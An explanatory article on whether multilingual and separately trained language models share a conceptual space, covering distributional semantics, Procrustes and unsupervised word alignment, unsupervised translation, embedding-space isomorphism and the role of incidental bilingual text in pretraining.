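# Multilingual language models and the question of a shared conceptual space across human languages

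## What would it mean for languages to share a conceptual space?

A language model is a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) that learns to predict missing or following pieces of text. Its training text can be in one language (a monolingual model) or several (a multilingual model). Researchers have found that such models arrange words and sentences in similar ways across languages, and some conclude that the languages share a conceptual space. A conceptual space is an arrangement of meanings in which similar meanings are close together, so "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "Tuesday". Two languages share a conceptual space if their meanings are arranged in the same way.

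The idea that all languages share a common base is older than language models. In July 1949 Warren Weaver, director of the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, sent about 30 acquaintances *Translation* (1949), a memorandum on translation by computer. Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, calls it probably the most influential publication of machine translation's early days. Weaver compared speakers of different languages to people in tall closed towers who shout to one another. The towers share one foundation, and anyone who climbs down finds a great open basement where it is easy to talk. Weaver suggested that the way to translate from Chinese to Arabic may be to go down to "the common base of human communication" and then back up.

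Part of Weaver's evidence was a wartime story about a mathematician who deciphered a coded message of about 100 words without knowing Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver supposed that the method relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, and inferred that all languages have some statistical properties in common. He added that people everywhere have much the same vocal organs, brains and elementary needs. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Weaver had consulted in 1947, was unconvinced. He thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague and their connotations too extensive. Inferring a base shared by all human communication from regularities in letters is a large step, and research on language models can tempt people to take the same step, though with far better data.

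### How a model learns from text

During training, an English model receives a stretch of text such as "she poured some cold" and computes a probability for every piece of text that could follow. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that did follow, "milk", and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "milk" more probable. After a very large number of such corrections, the model gives "milk" a high probability near words such as "cow", "coffee" and "refrigerator". A French model goes through the same process with "lait", and a Mandarin model with "niúnǎi", but none of the three models receives any information that these words correspond.

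To compute anything, a model must first turn words into numbers. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a word or a sentence, and one can read such a list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the idea with plain counting. They take every occurrence of a word in Wikipedia and count which other words stand within four places of it on either side:

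| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a point in five dimensions. The standard measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two rows, treated as vectors. The formula is cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. With counts like these, the cosine ranges from 0, for words that share no context words, to 1, for words that have the same context words in the same proportions. In the table, it is 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry", although "strawberry" is much rarer, and 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital".

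A full table of this kind has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most cells are zero. Language models learn much shorter lists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and no single entry has a label like "pie". Two models trained separately therefore have no axes in common. Researchers can instead compare the relative positions of points within each space, or look for a rotation that aligns one space with the other while preserving distances and angles.

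One point per word is too few, because many words have several meanings. Weaver had already suggested using context to tell them apart. He wrote that nobody looking through a mask with a slit one word wide can tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless", but that a wider slit showing the neighbouring words will settle it. A modern model also uses context, which it adds in layers, the successive steps by which it transforms its embeddings. "Fast" enters with the same embedding everywhere, and each layer mixes in information from the surrounding text, so that after a few layers the "fast" of "fast car" and the "fast" of "stuck fast" are different points. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studies small models with twelve layers. To get one point for a whole sentence, researchers usually average the embeddings of its words at a chosen layer.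 Some give later words more weight, because a model that works from left to right has more of the sentence available by then.

### Why the company of words carries meaning

The argument that counting a word's neighbours can reveal something about its meaning goes back to two linguists of the 1950s. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share some surroundings and differ in others. He proposed that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their surroundings differ. The British linguist J. R. Firth, in his contribution to *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (1957), expressed the idea in a sentence that textbooks still quote: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps".

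"Milk" and "lait" hardly ever occur in the same surroundings, because the words around "lait" are French. But their relations to other words can be similar. "Milk" may relate to "cow", "coffee" and "cheese" roughly as "lait" relates to "vache", "café" and "fromage". If French and English speakers do similar things with milk and write about them in similar proportions, the two patterns of relations should resemble each other, and so should the spaces that models learn from them.

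Harris and Firth meant different things by company, though. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) shows that Harris wanted to describe a language entirely by the positions of its elements relative to one another. For Firth, a text belonged to a situation with speakers, objects and effects, and the words around a word were only one part of its meaning. A model trained on text alone gets the relative positions that Harris studied but very little of the situation that Firth described.

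Firth expected differences between languages even within text. He noted that the words that typically accompany "Sunday", "Monday", "Friday" and "Saturday" in English would distinguish them from their counterparts in Chinese, Hebrew, Arabic or Hindi. "Friday" tends to appear with words about the end of the working week in English, while its dictionary equivalent in Arabic tends to appear with words about communal prayer. The distributional idea therefore predicts similar spaces only to the extent that communities use their words in similar ways.

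### Parallel text

Parallel text is text paired with its translation, sentence by sentence. For example, in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) matched about 1,650 sentences of *The Little Prince* across English, French and Chinese.

It matters a great deal whether translated text is used to train a model or only to study it afterwards. Meta trained NLLB-200 on such text to translate among 200 languages. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, took finished monolingual models and used translated sentences only to compare them and to fit a map between them. The phrase "without parallel data" means that no translation pairs were used, but training texts in different languages can still be related. The French and English Wikipedias cover many of the same subjects, though they are not translations of each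 other. Web pages also contain incidental bilingual text, meaning translations and mixed-language passages that nobody put there to teach translation. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues checked the non-English training texts in their main analysis for English and found at most 0.1 per cent.

### Words, concepts and representations

Words, concepts and a model's representations are easy to confuse. "Milk" is an English word. A person has the concept of milk if they can recognise milk, expect it to go sour and know where it comes from. A model's representation is a list of numbers computed from text in which the word occurs.

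Words don't match concepts one to one, even within a single language. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the English word "mouse" can mean a rodent or a device for moving a cursor. The Mandarin word "niúnǎi" literally means "cow milk", so a Mandarin speaker would not use it for breast milk, whereas an English speaker calls both "milk". Every experiment on models compares the representations of words or sentences that someone has judged to be translations, so any conclusion about concepts is an inference from that comparison.

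### Four claims

Researchers use the phrase "shared conceptual space" for rather different findings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) applies it to the inner workings of one multilingual model. Zada and colleagues apply it to separately trained models and to human brains. Weaver's basement would fit any of these. At least four claims are in play, and they run roughly from weaker to stronger:

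1. Some map carries the words of one language's space onto their translations in another's.
2. One multilingual model uses the same internal states for a sentence and for its translation.
3. Models trained separately, each on its own language, arrive at the same structure.
4. Human speakers of different languages share concepts, and text is enough to teach the structure of those concepts.

A map between two spaces should be judged by whether it finds correct translations that nobody used to build it, because a flexible enough map can fit the words it was built from even if the spaces don't match. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) built a map between English and Italian without a dictionary. On a standard test, it found the right translation 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the best method that used a dictionary. Both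 spaces came from Wikipedia, so this result alone cannot show how much of the match is due to common subject matter. If such maps failed for unrelated languages, or for texts on unrelated subjects, that would count against the claim that languages share a conceptual space.

The second claim concerns whether a single model processes each language separately or shares much of the processing across languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) searched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for features, which are directions or units that become active for one recognisable property. According to Anthropic's summary, asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness, and the model then answered in the language of the question. The method captures only a fraction of the model's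 computation, even on short prompts.

Internal states that cluster by language rather than by meaning would be evidence against reuse, but in practice models show a mix of both patterns. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compares the distance between different concepts in NLLB-200 with the distance between versions of one concept in different languages. The ratio was only 1.15 for single words, but it rose to 2.46 after the researchers subtracted a constant offset for each language. NLLB-200's training rewarded it for bringing translations together, so this result is weak evidence of what training on ordinary text would produce. There is also evidence that sharing has a drawback. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared matched models that had learned English together with different second languages. The same English concept could move toward either end of a contrast,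 such as individual versus collective, depending on the second language.

A single model might reuse the same structure across languages only because one set of parameters has to serve them all. Separately trained models don't have this constraint. If they still arrive at the same structure, the cause must lie in the texts, in the world the texts describe, or in the way people build and train models. Zhou and colleagues measured how similarly two models arrange the same sentences relative to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 36 language pairs, the score averaged 0.78 when the researchers matched each sentence with its translation and 0.17 when they shuffled the pairs. If the two averages had been close, the similarity would have come from the models' common design rather than from meaning. The case for a shared conceptual space would also be weaker if the effect disappeared between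 models from different developers or between distant languages. The effect was smaller between distant languages but did not disappear, with a score of 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic compared with 0.82 for English and German.

The last claim says that speakers of different languages share concepts and that a model trained only on text can recover them. Either part could be true without the other. Evidence for the first part has to come from speakers, through how they name and sort things, which things they judge alike, or how their brains respond. Zada and colleagues used brain scans of 113 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They fitted a statistical link between a language model's embeddings and the brain activity of one language group, and it also predicted activity in the other two. This supports the first part for one story and three languages.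 Stable differences in how speakers of different languages group things would count against it. The second part requires the model to recover the relations among concepts that people display, including those tied to one community's customs. Distinctions that all speakers make but that leave no trace in their texts would count against this part.

None of the statements about models implies the statement about people. A map between two spaces can be accurate on average and still pair the English "Friday" with an Arabic word that has a very different role in its speakers' lives. A multilingual model that uses one state for two words may be merging concepts that speakers of the two languages keep separate. Separately trained models might converge on regularities of written text that play no part in anyone's thinking. Whether even a perfect structural match would make two concepts the same is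 a further, philosophical question. The statement about people doesn't imply the statements about models either, since people could share concepts that current models learn poorly.

Models of this kind seem to bear out the work of Harris, who held that the structure he described exists in the language as much as any scientific structure exists in its data. He treated its existence in speakers as a separate question of fact, which the study of distributions does not directly investigate. To learn what habits speakers have, he wanted outside evidence, such as association tests or the new expressions that speakers form. He also denied that vocabulary matches any independent classification of meanings one to one. He noted that a person's store of meanings grows and changes over the years while the language stays fairly constant, and that people have ideas and feelings they cannot readily express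 in it.

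## How can words be matched across languages without translated text?

The first method for matching two embedding spaces needed a dictionary, though a small one. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) plotted the English words "one" to "five" beside the Spanish "uno" to "cinco", and did the same with some animal names. After they rotated the plots by hand, the English and Spanish points formed much the same pattern. They attributed this to shared concepts "grounded in the real world", such as that a cat is an animal smaller than a dog.

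They then translated the 5,000 most frequent words of one language with Google Translate and looked for a matrix W that maps each word's embedding x as close as possible to the embedding z of its translation. To do this, they minimised the sum of ‖Wx − z‖² over all the word pairs. To translate a new word, one multiplies its embedding by W and picks the word in the other language whose embedding is nearest to the result.

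With embeddings from several billion words of news, the first Spanish candidate was right for 53 per cent of the next 1,000 English words, and the right word was among the first five for 75 per cent. With much less text, the first candidate was right for 33 per cent of words into Spanish and 27 per cent into Czech, compared with 13 and 5 per cent when words were matched by spelling alone. From English to Vietnamese, it was right for only 10 per cent, even with a large corpus. These figures somewhat understate the method's accuracy, because Mikolov and colleagues counted synonyms as errors. Many of the real errors were close in meaning. For "imperio" (empire), the candidates were "dictatorship", "imperialism" and "tyranny".

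### Finding the best rotation

A matrix of this kind can stretch one part of a space and squash another. Later work mostly allowed only rotations (including reflections), which do neither. This restriction improved accuracy and also makes a good result more informative, since a rotation can fit well only if the two spaces already have nearly the same shape.

Finding the best rotation is known as the Procrustes problem. Let X be a table with one row per source word, and Y the table of their translations in the same order. The task is to minimise ‖XW − Y‖ over all rotations W, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The solution takes two steps:

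1. Compute XᵀY and its singular value decomposition, XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V are rotations, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers.
2. Drop Σ and set W = UVᵀ.

Expanding the square shows why this works: ‖XW − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the best W maximizes that trace. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into tr(ZΣ), where Z = VᵀWᵀU. Z is also a rotation, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity matrix, which means W = UVᵀ.

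Here is a toy example with four words in two dimensions:

| English | position | French | position |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | chien | (−1, 2) |
| cat | (3, 1) | chat | (−1, 3) |
| milk | (1, −1) | lait | (1, 1) |
| Tuesday | (−4, 1) | mardi | (−1, −4) |

For these points XᵀY has the rows (0, 30) and (−4, 0). One decomposition has U as the identity, Σ with 30 and 4 on its diagonal, and Vᵀ with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). So W equals Vᵀ, which is a quarter-turn anticlockwise. It maps "dog" at (2, 1) to (−1, 2), the position of "chien". A dictionary with only "dog" and "milk" would give the same W, which would then map "cat" to "chat" even though that pair was not in the dictionary.

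Now suppose there is no dictionary. The distances between the English words are 1, 2.2, 2.8, 5.4, 6 and 7, and the French words have the same six distances. The longest English distance is between "cat" and "Tuesday" and the shortest is between "cat" and "dog", so "cat" is in both pairs. In French, the word in both pairs is "chat", so it matches "cat". The word farthest from "chat" is "mardi", which matches "Tuesday", and the closest is "chien", which matches "dog". That leaves "lait" for "milk". Of the 24 ways to pair the four English words with the four French words, only this one preserves the distances.

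Matching words by distance fails if the arrangement is too regular. If "spring", "summer", "autumn" and "winter" sit at the corners of a square, in that order, and the French seasons sit in the same order on an identical square, eight of the 24 possible pairings preserve every distance. One of these, a quarter-turn, pairs "spring" with "été" (summer) and "summer" with "automne", and it fits as well as the correct pairing. Knowing that "spring" matches "printemps" still leaves two possibilities, one of which swaps summer and winter. A fifth word could identify the correct pairing, for example "snow", if it were close to "winter" and slightly closer to "autumn" than to "spring".

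Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of words, so an exact symmetry is unlikely. But nobody can check every possible pairing, and a search can get stuck on a wrong one that fits fairly well.

### Matching two vocabularies without a dictionary

Conneau and colleagues found a way to run this search at full scale. They started with 300-dimensional embeddings of the 200,000 most frequent words in each language, learned separately from that language's Wikipedia.

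**Adversarial start.** A second, small network called a discriminator receives one embedding at a time and estimates whether it is a mapped source word or a genuine target word. Training adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, while adjusting W to make them less accurate. As W improves, the cloud of mapped source words takes on the position and shape of the target cloud. This step uses no information about which words correspond. The researchers used only the 50,000 most frequent words in this step, because embeddings of rare words are less reliable, and pulled W back towards a rotation after each update.

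The program builds a provisional dictionary from this rough match by collecting pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours. If "gatto" is nearest to the mapped "cat", but some other English word is nearest to "gatto", the program leaves the pair out.

In the refinement step, the program treats these pairs as a real dictionary and solves the Procrustes problem on them. This gives a better W, which in turn gives a better dictionary. The program can repeat the cycle, although repeats usually added less than one percentage point.

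**Correction for hubs.** In spaces with many dimensions, some points are the nearest neighbour of a great many others. A word at such a hub turns up as the translation of all sorts of unrelated words. The remedy is a score called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

Here r is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose the mapped "milk" has a cosine of 0.60 with "lait" and 0.62 with the hub "chose" (thing), so cosine alone would match it with "chose". If r is 0.45 for "lait" and 0.60 for "chose", doubling each cosine and subtracting r gives 0.75 for "lait" and 0.64 for "chose". Subtracting the r for "milk" lowers both scores equally, so "milk" is matched with "lait".

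The researchers also had to decide when to stop training without checking against a dictionary, since the method was meant to work without one. They used the average cosine similarity between the 10,000 most frequent source words and their proposed translations, which rose and fell with the true accuracy.

The table gives the percentage of 1,500 test words for which the first candidate was correct. The last column shows results for a rotation fitted on a 5,000-word dictionary, also with CSLS.

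| | adversarial start only | with CSLS | with refinement and CSLS | with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 71.3 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| English to German | 63.1 | 70.1 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| English to Russian | 29.1 | 37.2 | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| English to Chinese | 18.5 | 23.4 | 32.5 | 42.7 |

The dictionary was no longer necessary for Spanish and German. For Russian and Chinese it still raised the results by 8 to 10 points, but they remained far lower than for Spanish. Even so, 32.5 per cent is striking given 200,000 candidates and no shared alphabet.

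A good part of this accuracy depends on the subject matter of the texts, even within one language. Accuracy between English and Italian was 66.2 per cent with embeddings from Wikipedia, but 45.1 per cent with older embeddings from general web pages. Conneau and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the choice of text and only about two points to the newer embedding algorithm. When they matched English to English, the method had trouble if one set of embeddings came from Wikipedia and the other from newswire, particularly with rarer words.

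### From words to sentences

Translating one word at a time produces poor sentences. In one of Conneau and colleagues' Esperanto examples, "mi" (I) became "sorry", so the English began "sorry sometimes speaks with my neighbor". In the autumn of 2017, two groups used matched words as the starting point for translating whole sentences: Lample, Conneau and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, and Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*.

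Both systems have an encoder, which turns a sentence in either language into a series of internal states, and a decoder, which turns these states into a sentence in a chosen language. Training alternates between two tasks.

The first is denoising, in which the system learns to restore a French sentence that has been damaged. Lample and colleagues dropped each word with a probability of 10 per cent and shuffled the rest slightly, while Artetxe and colleagues swapped neighbouring words. The damage keeps the system from learning to copy its input word by word, so it has to learn what a well-formed French sentence looks like.

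The second is back-translation. The current system translates a genuine English sentence into French, probably badly, and is then trained to translate that French back into the original English. The same happens in the other direction. As the translations improve, so does the training material for the next round. The first translations must preserve at least some of the meaning, and the matched words make this possible. When Lample and colleagues removed both the matched embeddings and the back-translation, their English-French score fell from 27.48 to 8.78.

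These scores are in BLEU, a standard automatic measure that compares a translation with one made by a person. Let p₁ be the share of words in the output that also occur in the reference translation, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Then

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

The factor B is e^(1 − r/c) if the output, with c words, is shorter than the reference, with r words, and 1 otherwise. Lample and colleagues' system translated one caption as "a man is standing near a bunch of video games in a bar". The reference has "by a group of" instead of "near a bunch of". Ignoring the full stop, the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words are 11/13, 8/12, 6/11 and 4/10, and BLEU is about 59. So a correct translation can lose 41 points because two words differ from the reference. The word-by-word version had "games video" and no correct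 sequence of four words, so it scores 0. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over a whole test set, and comparisons between different test sets mean little.

On short image captions, Lample and colleagues' English-French score rose from 8.54 for word-by-word translation to 32.76 after three rounds. The same network trained on translated captions scored 56.83. On news, the score rose less, from 6.28 to 15.05, which is about what the network achieved when trained on 100,000 translated sentence pairs. Artetxe and colleagues scored 15.56 from French to English and 10.21 from German to English. With denoising alone, their French-to-English score was 7.28, below the 9.98 for word-by-word translation, so back-translation was essential.

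Both experiments had somewhat more outside help than their titles suggest. Artetxe and colleagues started their word match from numerals, which French and English write the same way. Lample and colleagues made their news corpora from a large collection of translated sentence pairs, keeping only the English from one half and only the French from the other. No sentence had its translation in the data, but the two corpora were very similar in subject and style.

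Some errors resemble the square of seasons. Artetxe and colleagues' system translated "octobre" as "May" and changed 1,073 deaths to 1,064. Months appear in very similar contexts, as do large numbers, so the system had learned that a month belonged there but not which one.

### Why the matching often fails

All these methods assume that the spaces are approximately isomorphic, meaning that they have nearly the same shape. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested this in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. They linked each word to its nearest neighbours in the same language, then checked whether the network of English words had the same links as the network of their translations. The links matched in only one of ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations.

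Because an exact match is a strict requirement, they also devised a graded measure. For each network they took the matrix D − A, where A records which words are linked and D how many links each word has. They then compared the largest eigenvalues of the two networks' matrices (numbers that summarise a network's overall shape) and added up the squared differences. A total of 0 means that these eigenvalues are the same. The table lists this measure alongside the accuracy of Conneau and colleagues' method and that of a simple alternative that starts from words with the same spelling in both languages.

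| English to | no dictionary (%) | same-spelling words (%) | difference in shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
| Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
| Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
| Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |

The zero scores for Greek, Estonian and Finnish do not prove that these languages have a different conceptual space. About one run in ten succeeded, with accuracy similar to that for Turkish, and using words spelled the same in both languages was enough to reach 28 to 43 per cent. So a usable rotation existed, but the adversarial search usually missed it. More text did not help, as Finnish stayed at zero with a corpus of 1.7 billion words. But 28 per cent is far below the Spanish figure, so the search cannot be the only problem.

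Differences in subject matter also caused failures. Søgaard and colleagues took English and Spanish text from parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. Matching worked well when the text in both languages came from the same source, but accuracy was close to zero when the sources differed, even though this pair of languages otherwise worked best.

Matching without a dictionary can fail even within one language. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, made English embeddings with five algorithms from two separate samples of Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues' method matched over 99 per cent of the words when the same algorithm had produced both spaces, but none when the algorithms differed. Yet a rotation fitted on 5,000 known pairs matched 97 to 100 per cent of words between spaces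 from different algorithms, so those spaces had nearly the same shape. Hartmann and colleagues suspected that the search gets trapped in wrong solutions that no small change of W can improve. A failed match without a dictionary is therefore very weak evidence that two languages differ. The accuracy of a rotation fitted with a dictionary is a better guide to whether their spaces have the same shape.

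Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, used such dictionaries to test whether poor matches come from differences between the languages or from poor embeddings. Languages unlike English often have small Wikipedias, so the two explanations are easy to confuse. As a control, they matched English with English while reducing the training text on one side. A perfect match required a million sentences for frequent words and five million for infrequent ones, more than most small Wikipedias contain.

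Next they compared Spanish with Basque, an unrelated language from the same region. Each test word scores 1 if the right translation is the first candidate, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on, and a language's score is the average over the test words. With full Wikipedias, Spanish scored 0.757 and Basque 0.466, a gap of 0.291. The gap narrowed to 0.251 when they cut the Spanish text to the size of the Basque, to 0.243 when they chose articles on the same topics, and to 0.129 when they removed grammatical endings from both languages.

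Vulić and colleagues concluded that training conditions explain most of the differences between languages, but that seems too strong for this example. The last and largest step narrowed the gap between Spanish and Basque because Spanish fell from 0.663 to 0.533. Basque also slipped, from 0.420 to 0.404, and never got closer to English. Quechua ended up level with Spanish, but only on a sample so small that both scored below 0.1. The same controls only reduced the gap between Bengali and Tamil, which belong to different language families, from 0.152 to 0.121. The English control shows that too little text can ruin a match on its own, but it is less clear from these results how much of the remaining difference is due to the languages.

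Some of the mismatch in shape between two languages' embeddings may come from how their vocabularies divide up meanings. Vulić and colleagues mention the Spanish "dedo", which covers both fingers and toes, though they consider such cases relatively rare. Later work tried to change the embeddings instead of the map between them. *IsoVec* (2022) added measures of how similar the embeddings' shapes are to the training process. It describes mapping as effective for closely related languages with good text on matching subjects, a description that fits this line of research as a whole.

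### From matching languages to matching models

These experiments are now dated. Most of them represented each word as one fixed point, whereas large language models take context into account and translate without a separate map, possibly helped by translations scattered through their web data. But researchers later faced a new form of the same problem when they tried to match the sentence embeddings of different models.

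Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced a method called vec2vec. It receives a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, computed from different texts, and learns to convert one kind into the other. Small networks carry both kinds into a common space and out again. As in Conneau and colleagues' method, discriminators push the two clouds of points together. Three further conditions keep the conversion honest:

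- An embedding that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- An embedding converted to the other model and back should also return unchanged.
- Similarities between pairs of texts should survive the conversion.

For one pair of models, removing either of the last two conditions reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

The test was to find the right text among 8,192. Three of the models were built from the same base network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without conversion, so some of vec2vec's perfect scores are less impressive. Between models with different base networks, which are the important cases, unconverted embeddings scored zero and vec2vec scored between 82 and 100 per cent. Hartmann and colleagues had found only failure in a similar situation, though with single words instead of sentences. Vec2vec did worse with CLIP, a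 model trained partly on images, scoring between 0 and 72 per cent. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found that a near-rotation was enough and used no discriminators. The method resembles the toy example, but sentences have no fixed vocabulary to pair up, so the program first sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters. It then pairs the clusters in the way that best preserves their similarities to one another, just as the distances between "cat", "dog" and "Tuesday" identified their French counterparts. Because a single attempt is often partly wrong, the program makes 30 and combines them. Each sentence then has a profile of similarities to the clusters, and sentences with similar profiles serve as provisional pairs for Procrustes and further refinement. With about 26,000 sentences per model, Dar got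 between 96 and 100 per cent right in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor.

Both methods were tested on English text, not across languages. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on English questions and Wikipedia passages, and Dar used the same collection. One of the models is multilingual, but it too received English text. These experiments therefore compared different models on one language, whereas Conneau and colleagues had applied the same algorithm to different languages. Their success suggests that differently built models arrange English text in nearly the same way. It doesn't show whether a model trained only on Chinese would arrange Chinese text in that way too.

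## Do large language models learn to translate without parallel text?

People often say that large language models can translate without being trained on translations. If so, a model would have to work out how the languages correspond from separate texts in each, and every good translation would be evidence of a shared conceptual space.

The claim that large language models learn to translate without parallel text is false for some models. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) describes adding a small share of translated sentences to the training text as a common technique. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (2025) describes a translation model trained on 6.6 billion sentence pairs. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of translated training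 text in 36 languages. The claim is more plausible for models trained only on ordinary web pages and books, but those pages and books contain translations too.

### Translations that nobody added on purpose

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) was the first large audit of incidental bilingual text in a model's training data. It examined the training text of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. A program tagged the language of every token and picked out documents, or parts of documents, that contained a stretch of English and a stretch of another language. A second program then looked for sentences in the two languages with nearly the same meaning.

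About 1.4 per cent of the natural-language documents were bilingual, and 0.34 per cent contained at least one translated sentence. Because the corpus was very large, this small share still yielded more than 30 million sentence pairs between English and 44 other languages. The search ignored pairs without English, so the true number is higher. The pairs were also of good quality. A conventional French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

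Most bilingual text is not translation, though. When Briakou and colleagues read 100 English-French examples, they found translations in 20 and looser relations, such as summaries or paraphrases, in another 20. Fifty-five contained no translation, only foreign names and references, unrelated passages on one page, or people switching languages in conversation. The other five were detection errors.

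### Removing the bilingual pages

An audit shows that translations were available, but not whether the model needed them to learn to translate. Shao, Tang and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) by training models from scratch with and without bilingual documents. Each model had 1.35 billion parameters and learned from a web corpus of 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of German, Spanish or French.

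To find the bilingual documents, they estimated the share p of each language in a document and computed the entropy H = −Σ p log p. H is 0 for a document in one language and highest for an even mix. They took documents with H above 0.1 as candidates, and a large language model checked and sorted them. About 2 per cent of the corpus was bilingual:

- 14 per cent of these documents were parallel, such as thesis abstracts in two languages, dictionaries and Airbnb listings.
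- 72 per cent mixed languages without translating, as on Pinterest and in forums.
- The remaining 14 per cent combined unrelated text, such as an English article and a French notice about Flash Player.

For each language pair, they trained four models: one on all the data, one without any bilingual documents, one with only the parallel documents added back, and one with only the mixed-language documents added back. The table gives BLEU scores for prompts with five example translations.

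| | all text | no bilingual documents | only parallel put back | only mixed-language put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
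| published average | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

(The last three published averages are slightly too low for the rows above them, which give 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8. The pattern is the same either way.)

Removing 2 per cent of the documents more than halved the average score, and putting back the parallel ones, roughly 0.3 per cent of the corpus, restored nearly all of it. Shao and colleagues conclude that mixed-language text contributes very little. That holds for German, but in Spanish and French, putting this text back recovered between a quarter and three fifths of the loss. It is still much less effective for its volume than parallel text, since there is about five times as much of it.

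Part of the collapse was a failure to translate at all. In 1,000 attempts to translate from English to German, the model trained without bilingual documents answered in German 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 86.6 per cent for the model trained on everything. The remaining answers were mostly in English. The German answers were also poor, with a BLEU score of 7.7 compared with 17.4. They usually preserved who did what but lost the details. For example, the translation of "The students should receive a grant immediately" left out "immediately", and "kids" became "Familie" (family).

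These are very small models by current standards, and size seems to matter. Briakou and colleagues ran a similar test with scaled-down versions of PaLM, translating into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian without examples in the prompt. Removing all the bilingual text they could detect lowered the score of a 1-billion-parameter model from 12.5 to 3.9, but lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model only from 24.0 to 22.4. Larger models may be better at matching languages from separate texts. They may also learn more from the few translations that the filters missed, and this test cannot separate the two effects. Even an 8-billion-parameter model trained on supposedly English-only text scored 17.3, though it did this well only for languages in the Latin script.

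### What survives without translations

Other abilities declined much less in Shao and colleagues' experiment. On XQuAD, a question-answering test with the passage in one language and the question and answer in the other, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 30.4 to 27.5 per cent. On MLQA, where only the question was in a different language, the score rose from 21.7 to 23.2. Scores on reasoning and language understanding hardly changed.

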